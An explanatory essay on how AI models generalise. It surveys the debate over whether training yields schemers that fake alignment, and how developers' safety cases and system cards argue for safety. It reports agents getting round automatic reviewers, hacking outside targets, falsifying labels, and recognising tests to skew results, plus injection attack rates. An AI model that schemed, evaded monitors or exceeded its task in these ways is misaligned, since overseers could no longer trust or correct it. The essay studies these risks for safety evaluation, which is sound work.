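The figures, which are for the best linear readout from the network's internal activity, suggest that a simple restriction on the input can move a transformer from Kepler's rule towards Newton's. However, every orbit in these experiments had the same sun, so the masses played no part, and Liu and colleagues did not rerun the probe. The force can be read from the network's activity, but the network might not use it in a new task. The version with 100 positions also made more accurate forecasts, so a developer choosing between the two by forecast error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

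### When several models agree

The probe requires a candidate world model, and for many systems nobody has one. A common shortcut is to train an ensemble (several networks with different random starts) and trust an extrapolation if the networks agree.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested this shortcut on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre of a plane. At radii outside the training range, an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42. The ratio of its members' disagreement to that error was 0.09, so the members differed by only about 0.22. The ratio would be close to 1 if disagreement were a good guide to the size of the error.

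The members agreed because they all extrapolate the same way. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and beyond the training data it extends the last piece. Suppose several such networks learn x² from examples between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so each network continues along a line close to 6x − 9. At x = 6 they all predict about 27, but the correct answer is 36. If the target had been |x|, which is made of two linear pieces, the networks would have agreed just as closely and their predictions would have been right.

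We can write the error of member i as

eᵢ = b + uᵢ,

where b is the error that all members share and uᵢ is the part that varies with the random start. Disagreement depends only on the uᵢ. If these are independent with mean zero and variance s², the average of n members has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. Adding members reduces the second term and leaves b² untouched.

Agreement among the members is weaker evidence that an extrapolation is right if they would also often agree on a wrong one. Suppose an extrapolation is as likely to be right as wrong, and the members agree 95% of the time when it is right. If they agree only 10% of the time when it is wrong, agreement raises the probability that it is right to about 90%. If they agree 90% of the time when it is wrong, the probability rises only to 51%.

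Disagreement between training runs is more informative than agreement. The copies of BERT in the earlier experiments gave different answers about swapped subjects and objects, which showed that the training procedure had not determined which rule they would use. The game-playing agents trained with several different seeds ran past the coin, so their agreement was not evidence that they had learned the intended goal.

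Varying the architecture as well as the seed would expose some shared biases. In Rocha and colleagues' measurements on x², a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Comparing it with the ReLU networks would have shown that the answer at x = 6 was in doubt, although the correct value of 36 would still have been outside the range of predictions.

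Disagreement can also be higher at points that the training data could help predict. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on sin(x² + y²) within a small region. At distant points, their errors averaged more than 4. The function stays between −1 and 1, so always guessing zero would have been better. The function repeats as x² + y² increases, and for 56.3% of the distant points this repetition leads back to values covered by the training data. The networks disagreed more about these points than about the others. A search over formulas found the exact function and predicted these points almost perfectly, but only because sine was among the operations it could use.

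### What a built-in symmetry guarantees

The function 1/r² depends only on the distance r, not on direction, and Rocha and colleagues also trained an ensemble with this symmetry built in. Each member calculates r exactly from the coordinates and passes only r to an ordinary network. A point at a new angle but a familiar radius therefore gives that network the same kind of input as a training example. The ensemble's error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles.

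At unseen radii, its error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and disagreement among its members was still not a reliable warning. The symmetry does not constrain how the function changes with distance, so the network still had to extrapolate from the radii it had seen. Rocha and colleagues draw a general rule for inspecting designs, which is that a prediction is subject to the limits of every learned component used to compute it. For example, a network built to conserve energy can do so exactly and still predict the wrong path.

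They also make a stronger claim, which they acknowledge they have not proved, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data. For built-in symmetry, the narrower guarantee is enough to ensure that the prediction will not change with angle, however far the angle is from the training data. It does not establish whether the prediction should change. A classifier that ignores rotation will treat a handwritten 6 and an upside-down 9 as the same digit, as will every member of an ensemble built that way.

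## Simplicity and counting arguments about AI motives

In this debate, a schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Imagine two chatbots that answer every training question honestly. One does so because training made it honest. The other is a schemer, which answers honestly because it expects that its developers would retrain it if it lied. Both chatbots fit the training data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which one a training procedure would produce therefore depends on its inductive bias.

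Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that scheming is the default outcome of machine learning. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimated its probability at about 25%, while Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, estimated it at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates cover somewhat different cases. Carlsmith assumed a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope estimated the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems, and they doubt that such systems will have the kind of goals scheming requires.

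### Three ways to pass every test

Hubinger assumes that training will eventually become so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. In the coin game, for example, developers can keep moving the coin until running to the right no longer works. He then compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly. An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some other long-term goal and obeys so that training won't modify it.

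He illustrates them with three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ does so because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell.

Which kind we should expect depends partly on path dependence, the extent to which the final model depends on what happened earlier in training. Similar training runs can end in very different models if path dependence is high, but converge on essentially the same one if it is low. Hubinger cited the BERT copies that disagreed about swapped subjects and objects as evidence of high path dependence. He also cited two pieces of evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing useful for a long time and then settles on an exactly correct method. Mingard and co-authors also found that random sampling and gradient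 descent favour similar functions. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he regarded high and low as ends of a range and analysed each separately.

### If the path matters

If path dependence is high, we have to ask how many changes gradient descent must make to reach each kind of model, and how much each change improves performance. Hubinger starts with a model that has learned proxies such as "go right", which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. Training then improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time.

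The model becomes internally aligned only if its proxies become perfect before it learns about its own training. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely for a complicated goal, because early in training the model improves mostly by learning more about the world. To become corrigibly aligned, the model has to replace its proxies with a pointer to its own knowledge of what the trainers want. It can easily get that pointer slightly wrong, much as a duckling can follow the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and each mistake lowers its performance.

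The deceptive route is shorter because gradient descent only has to make the model care about its proxies over the long term. If the model can already plan and knows it is in training, it can work out that good behaviour now will protect those goals. Its performance then becomes as good as its understanding allows. After that, training puts little pressure on the goals to change, because they no longer affect how well the model performs.

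This argument works only if changing a short-term proxy into a long-term goal improves performance in steps small enough for gradient descent to follow. Carlsmith treats that as an open question. He also points out that until a model understands its situation, training penalises long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward. Even a model that has started scheming continues to change during training, so scheming may not stop its goals from drifting.

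Hubinger himself limits the argument. He guessed, though not very confidently, that a model trained only to predict text would not become deceptive, because its objective is so simple.

### If only the final model matters

Assuming low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. He treats each model as a body of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and much the same planning procedure, so any difference in description length must come from the objective. An internally aligned model has to contain a full statement of what the trainers want, while a corrigibly aligned model needs a correct pointer to what they want. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, whose length does not grow as the trainers' wishes become more complicated. He concludes that for a complicated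 enough training objective, the schemer has the shortest description.

Carlsmith expects a schemer's goals to need only slightly less description than a non-schemer's. Both kinds of model must represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail to perform well. Once a model has such a concept, using it as a goal may take little extra description. The schemer's advantage is then only the difference in the description needed to point to one concept rather than another.

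Hubinger accepts that the schemer does worse on speed. It has to work out that obedience serves its goal before it can start the task, and Carlsmith adds that it must also check for opportunities to escape or defect. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage in speed substantially outweighs the advantage in simplicity. He suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure.

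To weigh the two considerations against each other, we need a common scale. A speed prior provides one by giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. In a simple version, a program with a length of L bits and a running time of t has a weight proportional to

2^(−L) / t.

Doubling the running time then halves a program's weight, as adding one bit does. If scheming shortens the goal by four bits and adds 10% to the running time, the schemer has 16/1.1, or about 14.5, times the weight of a non-schemer. However, Hubinger notes that the size of a network usually sets a hard limit on computation. If the extra reasoning does not fit within that limit, scheming is impossible however simple its goal, and if the network has capacity to spare, the reasoning may carry no penalty. So we cannot tell which effect is larger from the general observation that schemers are simpler and slower.

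### The strict and hazy counting arguments

Carlsmith distinguishes two arguments that appeal to the number of possible schemers. The strict version assumes that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can get it with a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good strategy for achieving them. This would mean that more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, training will probably select a schemer.

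Carlsmith gives this version less weight than what he calls the hazy counting argument, because gradient descent might favour non-schemers even if there are fewer of them. According to the hazy argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He also discusses the argument that training selects for simplicity and that schemers can have simpler goals, but gives it little independent weight.

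The second premise depends on scheming being a good strategy, and Carlsmith has doubts about that too. If the model's goals drift, or if it is unlikely ever to gain much power, many goals would give it no reason to scheme. That would leave fewer possible schemers to count.

### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely fits its training data can do anything on other inputs. More functions are of the second sort, so by the strict argument we should expect training to find one of those.

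Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers, counting 0 to 9,999 as four-digit. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. The training set had 992 questions. By the counting theorem behind the no-free-lunch results, 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit it perfectly. Belrose and Pope report that the proportion of these with more than 50% accuracy on the remaining questions is too small for standard software to compute. We can still put a limit on it. With N remaining questions, the proportion that get at least half of them right is at most

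2^N × 19,999^(−N/2),

which is less than one in 10^184,000,000. The network nevertheless generalised to new questions.

They add that the argument implies wider networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better. Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks show that bad solutions exist, so a lack of them does not explain this. The example refutes the assumption that all functions that fit the data are equally likely, but it is less clear whether people who worry about scheming make that assumption.

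### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people design them to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere it gives contradictory answers, because we can divide up the outcomes in different ways. For instance, if we count only two outcomes, that something happens or that it doesn't, everything has a 50% chance.

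*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats something different as uniformly random, so the question has no answer until we know the method for drawing the chord. For AI systems, we would likewise need to know how training works.

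Some philosophers accept a restricted principle of indifference that applies only to whatever explains everything else. This could rescue the counting argument if an AI system had a separate goal that explained its behaviour, because we could then be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions. Belrose and Pope deny that AI systems have such goals. They think a system learns many habits suited to different contexts, and that talk of its goals is a way of summarising those habits.

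They also argue that an explicit internal objective need not become the goal of the whole system. For example, a hospital's planning system might generate many possible plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considers enough plans, it will find some that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the room forever and never operating. It will not blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in the classifier's training gives such plans an extreme score.

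That example is persuasive for a planner this simple. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith answers that people do have represented goals that explain their actions, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems never had goals in this sense.

### Counting programs instead of functions

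Hubinger objected in the same discussion to counting functions. He counts programs, or settings of a network's weights, and some functions have many more of these than others. A short program can be padded with comments or unused code in a huge number of ways without changing what it does. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem describes a similar effect in wide networks.

This way of counting gives a different result for the addition example. Storing the 992 training answers takes about 14,000 bits, because each is one of 19,999 numbers and needs about 14.3 bits. If an addition routine takes 500 bits in the same language, then among long programs of equal length, those that start with the routine outnumber those that start with the stored answers by a factor of more than 2^13,000. This holds even though the stored-answer programs can do anything on other questions. Counting programs therefore predicts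 that the learner will generalise.

A schemer, if one exists, produces good behaviour from general knowledge, planning and a goal. This can be compact, and it is not much like storing answers, so the failure of the addition argument is not evidence that training avoids schemers. But it does not follow that schemers outnumber other models when we count weight settings. Belrose answered that this would be a substantive claim about networks and could easily be false. Hubinger had illustrated his reply with programs for an idealised computer, which Belrose considers a poor guide to neural networks. Hubinger accepted that the idealisation is wrong in many ways but said he had used it to expose an error in the reasoning.

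Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are "two sides of the same coin". The string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that contains only the shorter string, and reads its goal from whatever random bits come next, has a simple description and a vast number of possible goals. Byrnes also argued that these goals might all survive training, because if a model is capable enough to scheme, the best way to achieve almost any long-term goal is to give the right answers for now. He accepted that this does not apply to systems that cannot scheme, such as the agent in the coin game, and that speed considerations count somewhat against deception.

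### An example with 20-bit programs

Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits and all strings are equally likely. Each program starts with a statement of its goal, in a code where no statement is the beginning of another, and the remaining bits have no effect. A goal that takes 8 bits to state leaves 12 bits free, so 2¹² = 4,096 programs have that goal. A goal that takes 12 bits leaves 8 free, so only 2⁸ = 256 programs have it. The 8-bit goal is therefore 16 times as likely.

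Now suppose the trainers intended the 8-bit goal, and 17 different 12-bit goals would each lead a model to scheme. Together, those 17 goals have 17 × 256 = 4,352 completions. If only these 18 goals are compatible with training, the intended goal is by far the most likely single goal, but the chance of getting a schemer is 52%. Hubinger's method of comparing the simplest model of each kind would favour the intended goal by 16 to 1. He regards that method as a good approximation for simplicity priors, but it fails here because it counts only one of the 17 equally long goals that lead to scheming.

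The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Each of the later rows in this table changes one assumption in the first.

| Assumption | Programs with the intended goal | Programs that scheme | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit intended goal and 17 scheming goals of 12 bits | 4,096 | 4,352 | 52% |
| The language states the intended goal in 5 bits | 32,768 | 4,352 | 12% |
| The language states the intended goal in 14 bits | 64 | 4,352 | 99% |
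| Scheming takes two extra bits of planning code | 4,096 | 1,088 | 21% |
| Only 7 of the scheming goals are compatible with training | 4,096 | 1,792 | 30% |
| 1,000 scheming goals are compatible with training | 4,096 | 256,000 | 98% |

The second and third rows differ only in the description language. The closest equivalent for a neural network is what the network can already represent and how easily training can use it. Pretraining on human text may provide a short way to state "be helpful", as Carlsmith's point about shared concepts suggests, but it may also provide short ways to state many other goals.

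The last two rows concern which goals are compatible with training. If training removes most long-term goals before the model understands its situation, few are left to count. If Byrnes is right about capable models, almost every goal is compatible. People who disagree about this will get very different probabilities from the same prior.

### What the hazy argument can still claim

Carlsmith answered Belrose and Pope with an example in which a man called Bob goes to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems sensible to think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that on another day he played golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about his leisure activities by counting, but we have learned hardly anything about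 what he likes to eat.

Carlsmith similarly argues that the fact that training does not overfit is weak evidence about scheming. It would be good evidence only if it revealed a property that training favours and schemers lack. One candidate is consistent behaviour on training and test inputs, but a schemer can be described as pursuing the same goal on both. Another is simplicity, but part of the dispute is whether a bias towards simplicity makes schemers more likely.

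The example defends the hazy argument against the charge that it leads to absurd results. It is less useful for estimating a probability, because nobody has a unit for counting ways of becoming a schemer that is as widely agreed on as a single restaurant. Even with such a unit, we would still need to know how strongly training prefers some ways to others. The hazy argument seems to justify taking the possibility of scheming seriously, but a specific figure such as 25% also requires Carlsmith's other judgements about training and the rewards of scheming.

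Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI motives to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible forms of a protein, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could not have found a working one by chance. But natural selection is not a random draw. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar comparison. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would produce legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

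These comparisons show that a trait can be rare among the possibilities without being rare among the results, but they do not show that training selects against scheming. Selection removes a protein that does not work, whereas a successful schemer passes the same tests as an honest model. Selection can separate the two models only through a difference in the resources they use, or through an inductive bias unrelated to their answers in training. In the essay's view, counting is still some evidence, but it deserves less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems.

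### Claims that inductive bias counts against scheming

Belrose and Pope also give positive reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. They describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, and say that scheming would require chains of if-then reasoning that shallow networks could hardly carry out. This is a good argument against scheming within a single pass through a network. It is weaker when a model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, although developers might then be able to read the scheming too.

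Another of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed subtle signs that it could escape. In the experiments on inoculation prompts, pretrained models did change their behaviour sharply when researchers restored a prompt from training. But those models had learned the connection from examples, and a schemer would have to respond to an opportunity it had never acted on before. The experiments therefore show that such a switch is possible, but not that training would produce it without such examples.

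Belrose and Pope also observe that the language areas of the brain do not pretend to process language in pursuit of a hidden aim. That comparison suits a model that only predicts text, but a system that plans and acts is probably more like a whole person. Carlsmith opens his report with politicians and job candidates who misrepresent their motives to get what they want.

### Which premises can be measured

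Several premises in this debate concern ordinary properties of training that experiments on networks can test. Researchers can study path dependence by repeating a training run with different seeds, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT. They could test how much deceptive reasoning hurts performance by training one model to reach its answers through an unrelated goal and another to reach them directly, then comparing the two under a limit on computation.

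Measurements of simplicity bias are harder to apply. In the 20-bit example, many longer goals together outweigh one short one, much as complex functions outweighed simple ones in Mingard and colleagues' networks with large initial weights. But Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's outputs, not the length of a goal inside a planning system. A schemer and an honest model have identical outputs throughout training, so this measure gives them the same score on training inputs. It can distinguish them only on inputs where the schemer would misbehave.

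Researchers could compare goals directly by measuring how much fine-tuning a pretrained model needs to adopt each one. The work on emergent misalignment comes close to this, but the fine-tuned models misbehave openly, and adopting a villainous character already learned in pretraining is not evidence of a hidden long-term plan.

Researchers can also plant deceptive behaviour in a model and test whether later training removes it. Hubinger has cited an experiment from his own team in which safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not large ones. This is relevant to whether scheming would last once it had started, but critics pointed out that it gives little evidence about whether training would produce scheming in the first place, or whether deception that arose from a model's own goals would be equally hard to remove.

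Other premises can't be tested by measuring inductive bias. Whether scheming is a good strategy depends on how closely people watch the system and what it could gain by waiting. Whether a future system will plan towards long-term goals depends partly on the tasks its developers choose. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is conditional on a system that plans this way, so even a perfect account of the inductive biases of today's networks would only partly test it.

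## How developers and evaluators justify claims about untested situations

AI companies release models while debate continues about how they generalise, and they publish their reasons for thinking the models are safe enough. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases first, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how AI developers could use them. Both system cards and safety cases contain claims about generalisation, because no developer can test a model in every situation it will meet.

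### "Better aligned" than the previous model

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra "is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, meaning roughly that it follows its developers' and users' intentions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results behind the claim, including these failure rates.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
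|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the tests with the reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot have trained on them. It added the planted targets after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match that test, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The score of zero is therefore some evidence that this training generalised to an unfamiliar opportunity to misbehave.

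OpenAI also took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, had both models produce that turn with simulated tools, and used an automatic monitor to grade the results for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, counts this small are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 69%.

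Comparing two models requires a weaker assumption than claiming a failure rate for either one. The rates may change in real use, as long as the model that did better in tests still does better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) offers some support for this assumption, since models that scored better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use. But the order can differ between behaviours. In the Codex simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

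The comparison also assumes that the monitor works equally well on both models. The monitor judged them by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught every serious failure by Sol but only half of Astra's, Astra's true count would be 68 against Sol's 73, and most of the improvement would disappear.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked the planted targets. That record fits the rule "attack nothing outside the assigned task", but it also fits narrower rules, such as leaving that kind of test equipment alone. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute counts against the broad rule. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs.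 When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

### Prior expectations in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) bases its risk assessment on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as "posing very low alignment risk". The card says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the resulting assessment of risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", another Anthropic model.

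This argument covers untested situations only if the tests can reveal any new property that matters, or if models that look alike in testing also behave alike elsewhere. The second condition can fail even for models with the same pretraining, as it did for the BERT copies that scored the same on the usual test but differed on swapped sentences.

Anthropic sets out its reasoning more fully in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. Both begin with a claim headed "Prior expectations" and then turn to the results of an alignment assessment. Anthropic bases its prior on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing "coherently or subtly misaligned research models". These are premises about inductive bias, and Anthropic deserves credit for presenting them as a separate step.

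Experience with earlier models supports claims about a new one only if the new model resembles them in relevant ways. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The case is a reason to distrust inference from a predecessor, but it is no reason to distrust testing, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem.

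Training incentives are evidence about whether a model will misbehave in ways that training would punish. They cannot be used to tell an honest model from a schemer, because both earn the same reward. The difficulty of making misaligned models on purpose is better evidence that training won't produce one by accident, provided that ordinary training can't produce one by a route researchers failed to try. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution here, because models became broadly misaligned after training on examples of only a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

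The less likely a misaligned model is to pass the assessment, the more a pass should lower the probability of misalignment. Suppose the prior probability of serious misalignment is 1%, and a well-aligned model always passes. If half of misaligned models would fail, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If 99% of them would fail, a pass lowers it to about 0.01%. If a misaligned model would always pass, the probability stays at 1%, however many tests there are.

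Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* claims that the model is unable to undermine the assessment, in part because the model has limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason will weaken as models improve, so a later report cannot simply reuse it.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of an earlier Claude model's system card. It praises the card's thoroughness but says that some of the reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The essay says this does not show that the model is unsafe.

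### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

So we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The same formula gave the limits for repeated training runs, with random seeds in place of trials. When the number of trials, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would still fail about a thousand times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million trials without a failure.

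The trials must be independent draws from whatever the claim is about. If the 3,000 trials are 50 attempts at each of 60 tasks, they provide good evidence about those 60 tasks and much less about others. The model could still reliably fail on almost 5% of tasks.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the formula, its failure rate under that prompt is below 0.015%. Under the basic version of the task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is about eleven times the limit, although only the prompt had changed. The limit was calculated correctly from the 20,000 clean runs,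 but it would have been wrong to apply it to the basic prompt.

### Methods and their assumptions

Developers and outside evaluators combine several kinds of evidence, each of which needs a different assumption.

| Method | What a good result makes unlikely | What a wider claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A high failure rate on inputs like those sampled | Real use consists of similar inputs |
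| Tests under deliberate shift | Rules that break under the changes tried | Other changes have similar effects |
| Adversarial search | Failures that this search finds easily | Real users and attackers do no better |
| Repeated training runs | Behaviour that depends strongly on the random seed | Later runs use a similar procedure |
| Inspection of internals | Mechanisms that the tools can recognise | The same mechanisms control behaviour elsewhere |
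| Monitoring after release | Frequent, visible failures in use so far | The monitor notices new failures in time |

Held-out tests are the only method in the table that directly estimates how often a model will fail, and only when the test inputs are sampled from real use. Many safety tests deliberately use unrepresentative inputs. OpenAI builds several of its tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such tests are good for comparing models and detecting when an old problem returns. The Codex simulation comes closer to a real sample, and Astra had no failures of the most severe kind in its 54,218 tasks. The corresponding upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 18,000, but it applies only to simulated use by OpenAI's employees. OpenAI says the results are less useful as a measure of safety outside the company.

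Evaluators test a model under deliberate shift by changing something they think might matter. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with prompts from several attacker programs, and half of the prompts came from a program that had supplied no training data. In the simulated office work, when OpenAI added its usual instructions about asking for confirmation, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra still had the lower rate, but the gap shrank from 15.4 percentage points to 5. Tests of this kind can remove the need for an assumption about one particular change, but not about changes that nobody thought of.

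In an adversarial search, people or programs look for inputs that make the model fail. Finding one proves that the model can fail, which random sampling might never show. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report on OpenAI's December post, notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

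It is also difficult to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. Gray Swan, a company that develops such tests, tried to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in material Astra was processing. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol. With 100 attempts, the figure for Astra would rise to about 45% if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but it would stay at 8.5% if the attack always succeeded in some scenarios and never in others. The average over 15 attempts is not enough to determine which of these is closer to the truth.

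Repeated training runs matter mainly for a developer's claim that its procedure will produce another good model. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a good result from one version is no substitute for testing the next, although it was not strictly a repeated run, because OpenAI had presumably changed more than the random seed. Agreement between repeated runs would not be enough either, since networks trained in the same way can share an error.

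Researchers who inspect a model's internals hope to learn which rule it uses, so that they can predict its behaviour on untested inputs. In 2024, UK AISI described how this could support a safety case. Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, could detect misalignment, and a red team or other evidence could show that the tools are accurate. For example, the red team could plant known flaws in some models and see whether researchers using the tools find them.

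The value of a clean inspection depends on how well planted flaws represent natural ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the tools find 90% of planted flaws without false alarms. If the tools do equally well on natural flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%. If they find only 30% of natural flaws, it lowers the chance to 7.2%. Inspection can find features that affect behaviour, such as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, but a tool can also read information from a network that the network does not use in a new task.

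A developer that monitors a system after release does not have to claim that a failure will not happen, only that someone will notice it and can limit the damage. OpenAI, for example, monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Monitoring relies on a different assumption about generalisation, because the monitor must detect failures that it may never have encountered. It is also of little help with harm that happens quickly and cannot be undone.

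### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A test may contain signs, such as an oddly convenient security hole, that real tasks lack. If a model's behaviour depends on those signs, test inputs and real inputs come from distributions that differ in a way that affects its behaviour, even if the tasks otherwise match. For example, the "saferous" rule is safe only while some condition holds, and that condition could be that the model sees signs of a test. In that case, tests that all contain such signs cannot distinguish it from the safe rule, however many are run.

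Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at high effort. Because of Astra's rates and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Trials might still provide some statistical evidence even if a model recognises about half of them as tests. Suppose Astra does not fail in any of 3,000 trials and says that it recognises 50.6% of them as tests. If it took the other 1,482 to be real, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such cases is 0.2%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 counted. But if it recognised those 1,482 as tests too and didn't say so, the trials would place no limit on its failure rate when it thinks a task is real.

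OpenAI's Codex simulation starts from real conversations to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Astra still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated conversations and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model voiced this awareness, Astra's reduction in serious flags was about 57%, close to the 53% for all tasks. OpenAI also asked a language model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation. These checks make it less likely that evaluation awareness explains the whole difference between the models.

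In its December study, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they will be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if models behaved better when they knew someone was watching. OpenAI suggests that this is partly because of what a model thinks a test is for. For instance, a model might take an obstacle in a test as a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

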